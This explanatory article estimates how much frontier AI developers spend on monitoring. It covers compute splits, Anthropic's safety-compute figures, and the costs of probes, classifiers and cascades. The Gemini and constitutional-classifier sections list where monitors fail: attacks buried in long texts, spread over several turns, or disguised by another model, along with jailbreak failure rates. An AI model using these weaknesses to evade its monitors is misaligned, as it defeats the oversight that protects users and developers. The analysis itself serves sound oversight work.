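# How much of an AI developer's budget should go to monitoring and observability

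## What counts as monitoring, and what it is a share of

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also run systems to watch what those models do. Monitoring means checking a system's behaviour while it runs, or soon afterwards, to catch harm. Observability, a looser term from engineering, means how far someone can work out a system's internal state from the data it produces. Software engineers also use the word for the tools that collect those data. Both monitoring and observability take money, chip time and staff. There is no single answer to how much of a developer's budget they should take, partly because people who quote a percentage rarely mean the same budget.

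A developer could truthfully say it spends "5 percent" on monitoring and mean sums that differ more than threefold, depending on what the 5 percent is a share of. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025. Five percent of that total is $485 million. Five percent of Anthropic's spending on compute (processing capacity on AI chips) is $205 million if it covers only the compute used to develop models, and $135 million if it covers only the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI could not separate wages from the other items in the remaining $2.9 billion, so 5 percent of the payroll is at most $145 million.

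### The four things a developer pays for

Live checks are the automatic part of monitoring. A classifier is a model that labels a text or an action, for example as harmful or harmless, and a developer can run one on every incoming request and outgoing answer. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the watched model's activations, the internal numbers that model already computes as it processes text. Live checks also cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. A check's overhead is the extra compute it needs, as a percentage of the compute the watched model uses. Engineers can limit overhead with a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute runs on everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that needs more.

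Logs are the stored record of requests, answers and actions. They use disk space more than AI chips, so they are a tiny part of a compute budget, but anyone reconstructing an incident weeks later depends on them.

Monitoring also includes paying people to review what the automatic checks flag, a cost that appears under wages. Their workload depends largely on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. At a million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 0.1 percent produces a thousand false alarms. The miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a monitor fails to flag, adds nothing to their workload, so a cheap review team is not evidence of a good monitor.

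Interpretability tooling is the software and specially trained components that show what a model's internal numbers represent. Much of it is still research, and its cost is counted under research and development (R&D). It belongs on the list because it makes a model easier to observe, even when no alarm depends on the result.

Safety budgets also cover work other than monitoring. Alignment training changes what a model tends to do, security protects the model and the company's systems from intruders, and testing before release checks the model for dangerous abilities. All of this may matter more than monitoring, but a "safety" figure that includes it overstates monitoring spending by an unknown amount. Some work falls under both testing and monitoring. If a team builds a classifier for tests before release and leaves it running after launch, it is sensible to count the cost of building it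 as testing and the cost of running it as monitoring. Monitoring agents that work on the developer's own code also counts, even though customers never see those agents.

### How a developer's money divides

Epoch AI divides spending into R&D compute (for developing models), inference (running trained models to produce answers or actions), staff, and everything else. The table gives its figures for four companies, and the last column is calculated from them.

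| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff and other | R&D as share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | no estimate | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | $2.9bn | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | $134m | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | $120m | 95% |

The data behind the rows differ in quality. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI worked from press reports of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue, with $4.1 billion spent on training. It estimated the cost of inference from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, and it calls the result "somewhat speculative". Epoch AI also had to guess part of the spending of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Reports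 gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, serving's share of total expenses varies enough between developers to change what a monitoring percentage means. Suppose Anthropic and Z.ai had both run checks that added 5 percent to the cost of everything they served. The checks would have cost Anthropic about 1.4 percent of its total expenses and Z.ai about 0.14 percent, so Z.ai would look ten times more careless even though both ran the same checks.

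The split also changes from year to year. Epoch AI put OpenAI's R&D compute at a projected $9 billion in 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the same year. If both figures hold (they come from different reports), R&D fell from about 74 to 55 percent of OpenAI's compute. Anthropic's R&D share seems to have risen. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

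"Training cost" is a poor denominator for a monitoring budget because it usually means the cost of the final training run, the one that produces the released model, and that is a small part of what developers spend on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending $50 million on monitoring would therefore have equaled about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024, but 1 percent of its spending on R&D compute. These shares are rough, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, are excluded. They are also shares of spending. Final runs probably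 account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more during experiments.

By contrast, staff numbers can overstate monitoring's share of the budget, because these companies employ few people for their size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Based on the 2025 figures, if Anthropic had spent a tenth of its payroll on monitoring, that would have been no more than 3 percent of its budget.

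All these totals are growing very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023, $2.5 billion in 2024, $6.8 billion in 2025, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's bill has roughly tripled each year, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026.

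If monitoring is measured as a share of total operating expenses, the total includes items that have little to do with AI. Compute was already Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter it reached $9.863 billion, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*, which cites the company's stock-market filing. That was 56 percent of the quarter's total operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But the total includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, compute's share would be 64 percent, and monitoring's share would rise in the same proportion.

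The last difficulty is deciding whose compute to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI developers' models through their own clouds. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded 20 percent of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI says that including or excluding this compute may change its estimates by 10 to 25 percent, and that the developer may not control the machines. The problem is worse at Google DeepMind and Meta, where the AI lab uses its parent company's chips and outsiders cannot cleanly separate the lab's compute from the rest of the company's.

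### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for R&D and 40 for serving customers, which is about Anthropic's split in 2025. Safety research takes 6 percent of the R&D compute, or 3.6 units. That is the share Anthropic estimated for one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Checks on customer traffic add an overhead of 5 percent of the serving compute, or 2 units. Together they use 5.6 percent of all compute. Because the two percentages are shares of different parts of the total, adding them would give 11 percent, about twice the correct figure.

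In general, if *r* is the share of compute that goes to R&D, *s* the share of R&D compute that goes to safety research, and *h* the overhead of the checks on serving, then

share of all compute = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

(Strictly, the 2 units either come on top of the 100 or already sit inside the 40. Both corrections give 5.5 percent.)

With *s* and *h* this close together, the split between R&D and serving hardly affects the result, which is 5.7 percent at 70 units of R&D and 30 of serving. The split matters much more when the two rates are far apart. With an overhead of 25 percent, monitoring takes 13.6 percent of all compute at a 60/40 split and 11.7 percent at 70/30, even though the developer checks each request just as closely.

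The 5.6 percent covers more than monitoring, because 3.6 of the units are for safety research of every kind. If a third of that research concerned monitors and interpretability, monitoring would take 1.2 units for research and 2 for checks on customer traffic, or 3.2 in total. If internal agents used 10 of the 60 R&D units, checks with the same 5 percent overhead would add half a unit, which a developer that counted only customer traffic would leave out.

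Applying the original 5.6 percent to Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 gives about $550 million, or 3.2 percent of operating expenses. This excludes reviewers' wages and most of the cost of storing logs.

### One-off and running costs, average and marginal spending

Some monitoring costs arise once and others with every request. Training a classifier, building a log store and fitting interpretability components to a model are one-off costs, but developers replace their models several times a year and may then incur them again. Screening, storage and review are running costs. Comparisons with other industries can go wrong by mixing the two kinds of cost. Process plants state their spending on instruments as a share of fixed capital investment, the cost of building a plant ready to run, whereas the overhead of a classifier is a running cost.

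As a developer's budget grows, a fixed outlay on tools becomes a smaller share of it, while overhead keeps its share because it rises with traffic. A $100 million outlay on tools is 1 percent of a $10 billion compute budget. If the budget quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's has been doing, the same outlay next year is a quarter of 1 percent. A developer's monitoring percentage can therefore fall steeply without any cuts, and a rule that fixed the percentage would require the developer to buy four times as many tools even if it had no use for them.

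The other distinction is between average and marginal spending. The percentages above are all average shares, meaning total monitoring spending divided by the whole budget. Marginal spending is the next dollar, and whether to spend it depends on how much more the developer would catch. Two developers that each spend 5 percent on monitoring can differ widely in what they would gain by spending more. One might spend it all on screening chat requests, where further spending would catch almost nothing, and leave its internal agents unmonitored, where even a little spending would catch a lot. The other might already cover both and have little left to gain.

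The next unit of compute may also cost more than the average one. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 primarily on compute bought under short-term commitments, which, as Nolan reported, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. A monitor that the company added at short notice would run at that higher price unless it displaced other work. When chips are scarce and customers are waiting, displacing work that serves them would lose sales. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute that quarter, by Sacra's figures. That compute includes research, so each dollar of serving capacity moved to monitoring would lose more than $1.72 in sales.

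## What AI developers say they spend

The 6 percent in the worked example comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. The post also gives figures for how much of Anthropic's R&D the Claude models perform and how closely the company oversees its agents. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the leading developers to slow down together. Such a slowdown needs numbers that outsiders can check, and Anthropic argued that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

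### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate compares the compute used for safety research with all the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the safety figure excludes research that made models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which Anthropic treats as a separate pool. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because of these exclusions.

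The 6 percent figure is probably too low for safety work as a whole. As an estimate for monitoring, it could be too high or too low, because it includes safety research unrelated to monitoring but omits the compute Anthropic uses for classifiers that check live traffic.

The rule on mixed research could change the estimate a great deal. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so under Anthropic's rule none of that compute would count as safety. If mixed work of this kind took a tenth of R&D compute (an invented figure), counting half of it as safety would raise the estimate from 6 to 11 percent. Chip logs can confirm how much compute a project used, but someone still has to judge what the project was for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a way to avoid that judgement by making companies publish nearly everything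 their safety compute produces.

One week is also a short sample. Large training runs use many chips for weeks or months, so safety's share depends on what else is running. Suppose safety research used 6 units of computing out of 100 in the July week and a large training run used 30. If that run had ended a week earlier and its chips had sat idle, the same research would have made up 8.6 percent of the total. In practice Anthropic would give the chips to other projects, and the share would depend on which ones. The July figure gives a rough idea of the share in mid-2026, but one figure isn't enough to tell whether the share is rising or falling. Anthropic hopes to keep publishing these figures, and a second one produced by the same method would be more useful than a more precise version of the first.

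Anthropic's compute cost about $750 million a week in the third quarter of 2026. If at least two thirds of that went to R&D, as Downing estimated for the first half of the year, safety research used $30 million to $45 million of compute a week. The higher figure assumes that all of the compute went to R&D. If the July week was typical, safety research used about $390 million to $590 million of compute over the whole quarter.

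Press reports disagree about what a second number in the post, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 says it is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, while EconoTimes says it is AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute. If IT之家 is right, safety gets twice the share of compute in AI-driven research that it gets in Anthropic's research in general. If EconoTimes is right, the number is more useful for a monitoring budget, because it indicates how much internal activity the company's monitors have to cover. In the worked example, that would be about 7 of the 60 R&D units rather than the 10 assumed there. That activity is growing quickly. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

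### Financial filings

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure of accounts and risks that a company files before first selling shares to the American public. On the cover it describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Delaware law sets no minimum spending for that duty, and US accounting rules do not require companies to report safety as a separate expense.

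Most of the cost of running monitors would fall under Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half. That bill would cover both the chips that run classifiers and the chips that train models, so an investor cannot work out monitoring's share from the total. The filing's better-known figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), is not a usable measure of the budget because very little of it was spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to a rise in Anthropic's share value, which forced the company to revalue notes it had issued.

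Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and read the filing closely, also thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". That would make sense in a document for investors, who may see safety spending as money they will not get back. The September post was for the public and governments, and in it Anthropic stressed that its 6 percent was an underestimate. A company can have good reasons to make the same spending look small to one audience and large to another, which is an argument for having outsiders measure it. Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

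The filing does give some indication of what Anthropic could afford. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so cash hardly limits its monitoring. Chips are a tighter constraint. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5 billion of short-term compute was behind the third quarter's $567 million operating loss. The loss was about as much as Anthropic spent on safety research that quarter. A given percentage will amount to far more money in future. Rijo puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion, and 1% of that is almost $9 billion.

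Anthropic also gives investors a reason to want more monitoring. It warns that its autonomous systems could expose it to liabilities that insurance may not cover (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Anthropic would have to pay for uninsured accidents itself, so it would save money whenever a monitor prevented one.

### Other developers

OpenAI's best-known percentages can't be ranked against Anthropic's 6 percent because they measure different things. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total compute in some launches, but this is compute used to run products. In 2023 it also pledged 20 percent to future research. A developer that ran compute-heavy live checks and did little safety research would score high on a measure like OpenAI's 16 percent and low on Anthropic's.

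For Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, outside estimates at least provide a total against which safety compute could be measured. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of them uses, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and divides it between R&D and inference. It counts the compute a developer uses, which can differ widely from what the developer owns, since some rent most of their capacity. But these estimates don't show how much of either R&D or inference goes to safety. Someone inside the company has to label the work, and two companies may label the same project differently. Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons between laboratories would need a common method and independent verification.

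### Staff

Anthropic cautions that compute is a poor guide to effort, because safety research usually needs less of it than training frontier models does. Staff time is a better guide, and the two shares can be far apart. Let *c* be safety's share of R&D compute, and let *k* be the compute an average safety researcher uses, as a fraction of what other researchers use. Then

safety's share of research staff = *c* / (*c* + *k*(1 − *c*))

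With *c* at 6 percent, safety's share of staff is also 6 percent if everyone uses the same amount of compute. It is 11 percent if safety researchers each use half as much as their colleagues, and 20 percent if they use a quarter as much. These values of *k* are only illustrations, but in the last case a developer could truthfully report 6 percent of compute or 20 percent of staff for the same group of people. Comparing one company's headcount share with another's compute share would therefore be badly misleading.

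Headcount is also an imprecise measure of spending on monitoring. "Safety staff" can mean the engineers who build and run classifiers, the researchers who study a model's internal workings, the people who train models to behave well, or all of them, and only some of these people work on monitoring. Contractors who review alerts do monitoring work but may not be counted as employees.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic sends about 50 transcripts of its agents' work to human reviewers each week. Even if each transcript took four hours, five people working full time could review them all. But the low number is not necessarily a sign of efficiency, since Anthropic warns in its S-1, as Franzen notes, that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace.

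### Publications

Outsiders can count what laboratories publish without asking permission. In January 2026, Finke (2026) did this for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke had a language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a new publication was about safety changed over time.

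The curve for Anthropic fell clearly, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised Finke, because people who work on AI safety generally rank Anthropic first, and Finke concluded that its reputation dates mostly from around 2023. Finke also offered a more mundane explanation, that Anthropic's product side had become more vocal. If a company publishes ten safety posts every year while its other posts rise from ten to thirty, safety falls from 50 to 25 percent of the total even if no researchers change jobs.

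The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so recategorizing one post changes a year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke acknowledged that the 90 percent confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. That leaves Anthropic's downward trend as the firmest result. But when Finke posted the count on a discussion forum, one commenter pointed out that much of Anthropic's alignment work appears only on a separate blog, which Finke's program had not read. Finke agreed to add it in a second version.

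A commenter raised the more damaging objection that laboratories publish little of their main capabilities work. Finke replied that successful results should come out after about six months. The commenter disagreed, saying that frontier laboratories rarely share research that would improve frontier models, though many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful. If the commenter is right, safety's share of published work is larger than its share of all research, possibly by a lot. For example, a laboratory with 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects might publish a tenth of the capabilities projects and nine tenths of the safety projects. It would then publish nine papers of each kind, so safety would account for half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects.

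Google DeepMind's figure is biased in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini language models, which lowers safety's share. Finke thought its papers were still a better guide to how researchers spend their time than the other companies' blog posts. That may be true, but the objection about unpublished capabilities work also applies to Google DeepMind.

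For budgeting, the most serious weakness, which Finke named, is that every publication counts the same. A short post about a cheap probe counts as much as a paper that needed thousands of chips. Finke suggested weighting publications by their number of authors, which would bring the count closer to staff time but still leave out work that laboratories keep secret. The count can suggest how a company's public priorities are changing, but it is no basis for estimating spending.

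### What can be inferred about monitoring alone

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company log that lists monitoring as its own type of workload. A disclosure based on such a log would show what share of compute goes to monitoring. Without one, Anthropic's numbers still give a rough range for its own share, but the estimate requires guessing how much of the safety research concerns monitors and interpretability, and how much of the serving compute goes to live checks. R&D's share of compute can stay at two thirds, the low end of Downing's estimate.

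| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Part of safety research that concerns monitoring | 10% | 50% |
| Live checks as share of serving compute | 1% | 16% |
| Monitoring research as share of all compute | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Live checks as share of all compute | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Total | 0.7% | 7.3% |

The high guess for live checks uses OpenAI's 16 percent as a share of serving compute, which may be far too high for Anthropic. Neither total includes wages, logs or checks on internal agents. Both could also be higher if they included mixed research that Anthropic did not count as safety.

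A tenfold range is too wide to set a budget by. About three quarters of the gap between the totals comes from live checks, so finding out what it costs to screen requests and answers would narrow the range much more than a breakdown of Anthropic's safety research would.

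## The cost of screening requests and answers

Published figures for screening overhead range from about 1 percent to almost 24 percent. Much of the gap comes from which checks a developer uses and how much of its traffic goes through the expensive ones.

### How developers check a request

A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system can stop the answer or send the conversation for further review.

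The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe requires only some extra multiplication and addition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion learned weights. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate checker would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe can also keep scoring while the model writes its answer. In training, Anthropic's engineers average the scores over 16 tokens so that one stray word doesn't set off an alarm.

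A separate classifier is usually a small language model retrained for the job. It can't use the main model's activations, so it has to process the whole text again, and its overhead depends on its size relative to the main model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that checking requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 percent to the cost of inference. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, a probe did about as well as a separate classifier with 2 percent overhead. They assumed an overhead of 0.1 percent for the probe, because Anthropic keeps the details needed for an exact figure confidential. They also retrained only the last layer of the main model as a classifier. This had an assumed overhead of about 4 percent and slightly outperformed a separate classifier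 with 25 percent overhead.

When a request needs more judgement than a classifier's score provides, a reasoning model can read the text alongside a written policy, work through how the policy applies, and give a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner. Staff can change what it blocks by editing the policy, whereas changing a classifier requires collecting new examples and retraining it.

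The drawback is that judging a short answer can take more compute than producing it, because a reasoning model writes out its reasoning one token at a time. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, and runs Safety Reasoner only on that content. OpenAI also found that the extra compute doesn't guarantee a better verdict, since a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

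### Delay, memory and accuracy

Checks can also keep users waiting. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured a delay of about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shared the main model's run, and 50 to 90 milliseconds for three separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the probe ran on a laptop chip and read small models, mostly of about a billion parameters, while the classifiers ran on a desktop graphics card.

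*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) tested probes and separate classifiers with the same main model, Llama 3.2 3B. On its own, the model took 26 milliseconds to produce one token. It took 30 to 40 milliseconds with a probe attached, and 88 to 123 when a separate classifier checked the request first. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to write, but it matters more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps if each step has to wait for a check.

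A developer can avoid most of the delay by running the classifier at the same time as the main model, or by showing the answer before the check has finished, as OpenAI sometimes does, but neither method saves compute. Separate classifiers also take up memory, which leaves less for other work on the same chip. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's tests, the largest classifier raised peak memory from 6.5 to 22.8 gigabytes, while none of the probes raised it above 7 gigabytes.

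The slower checks were often more accurate, but not always. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless requests, Llorente-Saguer's probe caught 80 percent of the harmful ones. Among the three separate classifiers, Llama Guard 3 caught 93 percent and WildGuard caught 99.6 percent, but ShieldGemma, the largest and slowest, caught only 30 percent. A 1 percent false-alarm rate is still far too high for a system that blocks requests outright.

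### The cascade formula

A cascade keeps most of the accuracy of an expensive check without running it on everything. Let *c*₁ be the cost of the first check and *c*₂ the cost of the second, both as percentages of the main model's compute, and let *p* be the share of traffic that the first check passes on. All traffic incurs *c*₁. Only the share *p* also incurs *c*₂, which adds *p* × *c*₂ on average. So

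overhead = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Suppose a probe adds 0.1 percent overhead and passes 5 percent of traffic to a classifier that would add 50 percent if it ran on everything. The total overhead is 0.1 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.6 percent, nearly all of it from the classifier. Halving the share of traffic passed to the classifier would reduce the total to 1.35 percent, while eliminating the probe's overhead would only reduce it to 2.5 percent.

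Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the same formula, but count only harmless requests in *p* because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. On that assumption, a developer spends almost all of the second check's budget on harmless requests that the first check flagged by mistake. A more accurate probe therefore saves money and also catches more harmful traffic.

The formula assumes all conversations are equally long. If the conversations that the probe passes on are twice as long as average, 5 percent of requests contain 10 percent of the text, and the overhead in the example rises to 5.1 percent. A developer budgeting for a cascade should therefore measure *p* as a share of tokens.

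A third check likewise adds cost only for the share of traffic that the first two send on to it. Human review of alerts is often the last stage. A cascade can also fit inside a single probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that does more arithmetic only when its first, simplest calculation leaves the answer uncertain. It often came close to the accuracy of the full probe while using only slightly more parameters than a simple one.

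### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published enough about its constitutional classifiers to test the formula on a real system. These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which language models use to generate training examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first generation of these classifiers. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), compared with 14 percent for the unguarded model. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7 percent and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage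 points.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported a system that used much less compute. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that read the answer together with the request, which made the checks harder to defeat but took 50 percent more compute. They then built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier that used about a third as much compute as the main one screened everything and passed about 10 percent on to the main one. Finally they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. For those conversations, the system combined the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

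| System | Compute for checks (first-generation design = 100) | Serious failures per million test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe saved so much because it replaced the small classifier, which accounted for most of the cascade's cost. In the formula, if the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one and passes on 10 percent of what it screens, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that, the same share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Replacing it with a nearly free probe that passes on 5.5 percent lowers the 0.43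 to about 0.055, an eightfold saving that also matches their figure.

The cascade of two classifiers saved less than the formula predicts. Updating the large classifier had already cut costs threefold, from 150 to about 50 on the table's scale. By the formula, the cascade should then have cost about 22, but it cost 27.8. Perhaps the conversations the small classifier passed on were longer than average, or it cost slightly more than a third as much as the large one. Costs fell by a factor of about 43 in total: 3 from the update, nearly 2 from the cascade and 8 from the probe.

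The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the earlier checks' cost, not of the cost of running the model. The earlier checks added 23.7 percent to that cost, and 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the overhead as roughly 1 percent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The large classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it guards, so the percentage overhead is higher for cheaper models, such as the Sonnet 4.5 used in the month-long trial on real traffic. On a model that cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0, the same checks would add about 5 percent.

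Anthropic also says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design, it refused 0.073 percent of real traffic. Compared with that rebuilt version, refusals fell by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate ones.

The safety results are based on few failures. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's rate, they would have expected three or four in the final system, and would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that the final system is stronger, though they give no sign that the 43-fold saving weakened it.

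### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind used probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, which look a lot like the questions that programmers and security staff ask every day. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a request. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the same request, and the findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

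The cascade clears requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above a higher one, and sends only the uncertain requests in between to a language model. Sending 8 percent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack because attacks are rare.

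Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all requests were equally long, passing 8 percent of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all, so the cheaper result must come from passing on fewer requests or shorter ones. Length could easily account for the difference, since the test requests ranged from a few words to about a million tokens. They estimate that checking every request with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of serving requests. Screening at a fiftieth of that added cost would add about 2 percent.

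The error rates below are for a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole request, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and Flash.

| Type of request | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
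| Misses: attacks within very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: attacks that another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack within a very long text, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score, which solved the problem at almost no running cost. Training a probe on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe works only with the activations of the model it was trained on, so a developer would have to pay for that training again with each new model.

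Even the selected probe missed twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash did, but Flash raised twice as many false alarms on harmless security questions. Combining the two helped because they make different mistakes.

### OpenAI's 16 percent, and why the figures differ

The peak of 16 percent that OpenAI reported for safety reasoning in some launches is a share of total compute, whereas Anthropic's 23.7 percent for its first classifiers is an addition to the main model's compute. Measured against the 84 percent of compute used for everything else, OpenAI's peak is an overhead of 16 / 84, or 19 percent. This is not far below the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, and about 19 times the overhead that Anthropic now reports.

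Part of the difference is timing. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. Its 16 percent is the highest figure from those launches, so it reflects how much compute a cautious launch can use and is a poor guide to an ordinary month. Anthropic's 1 percent is for a system that engineers had already spent a year making more efficient.

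The companies also check different things. Anthropic's classifiers screen text for one group of dangers. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner covers many policies, and it checks images and videos from Sora 2 repeatedly as they are generated.

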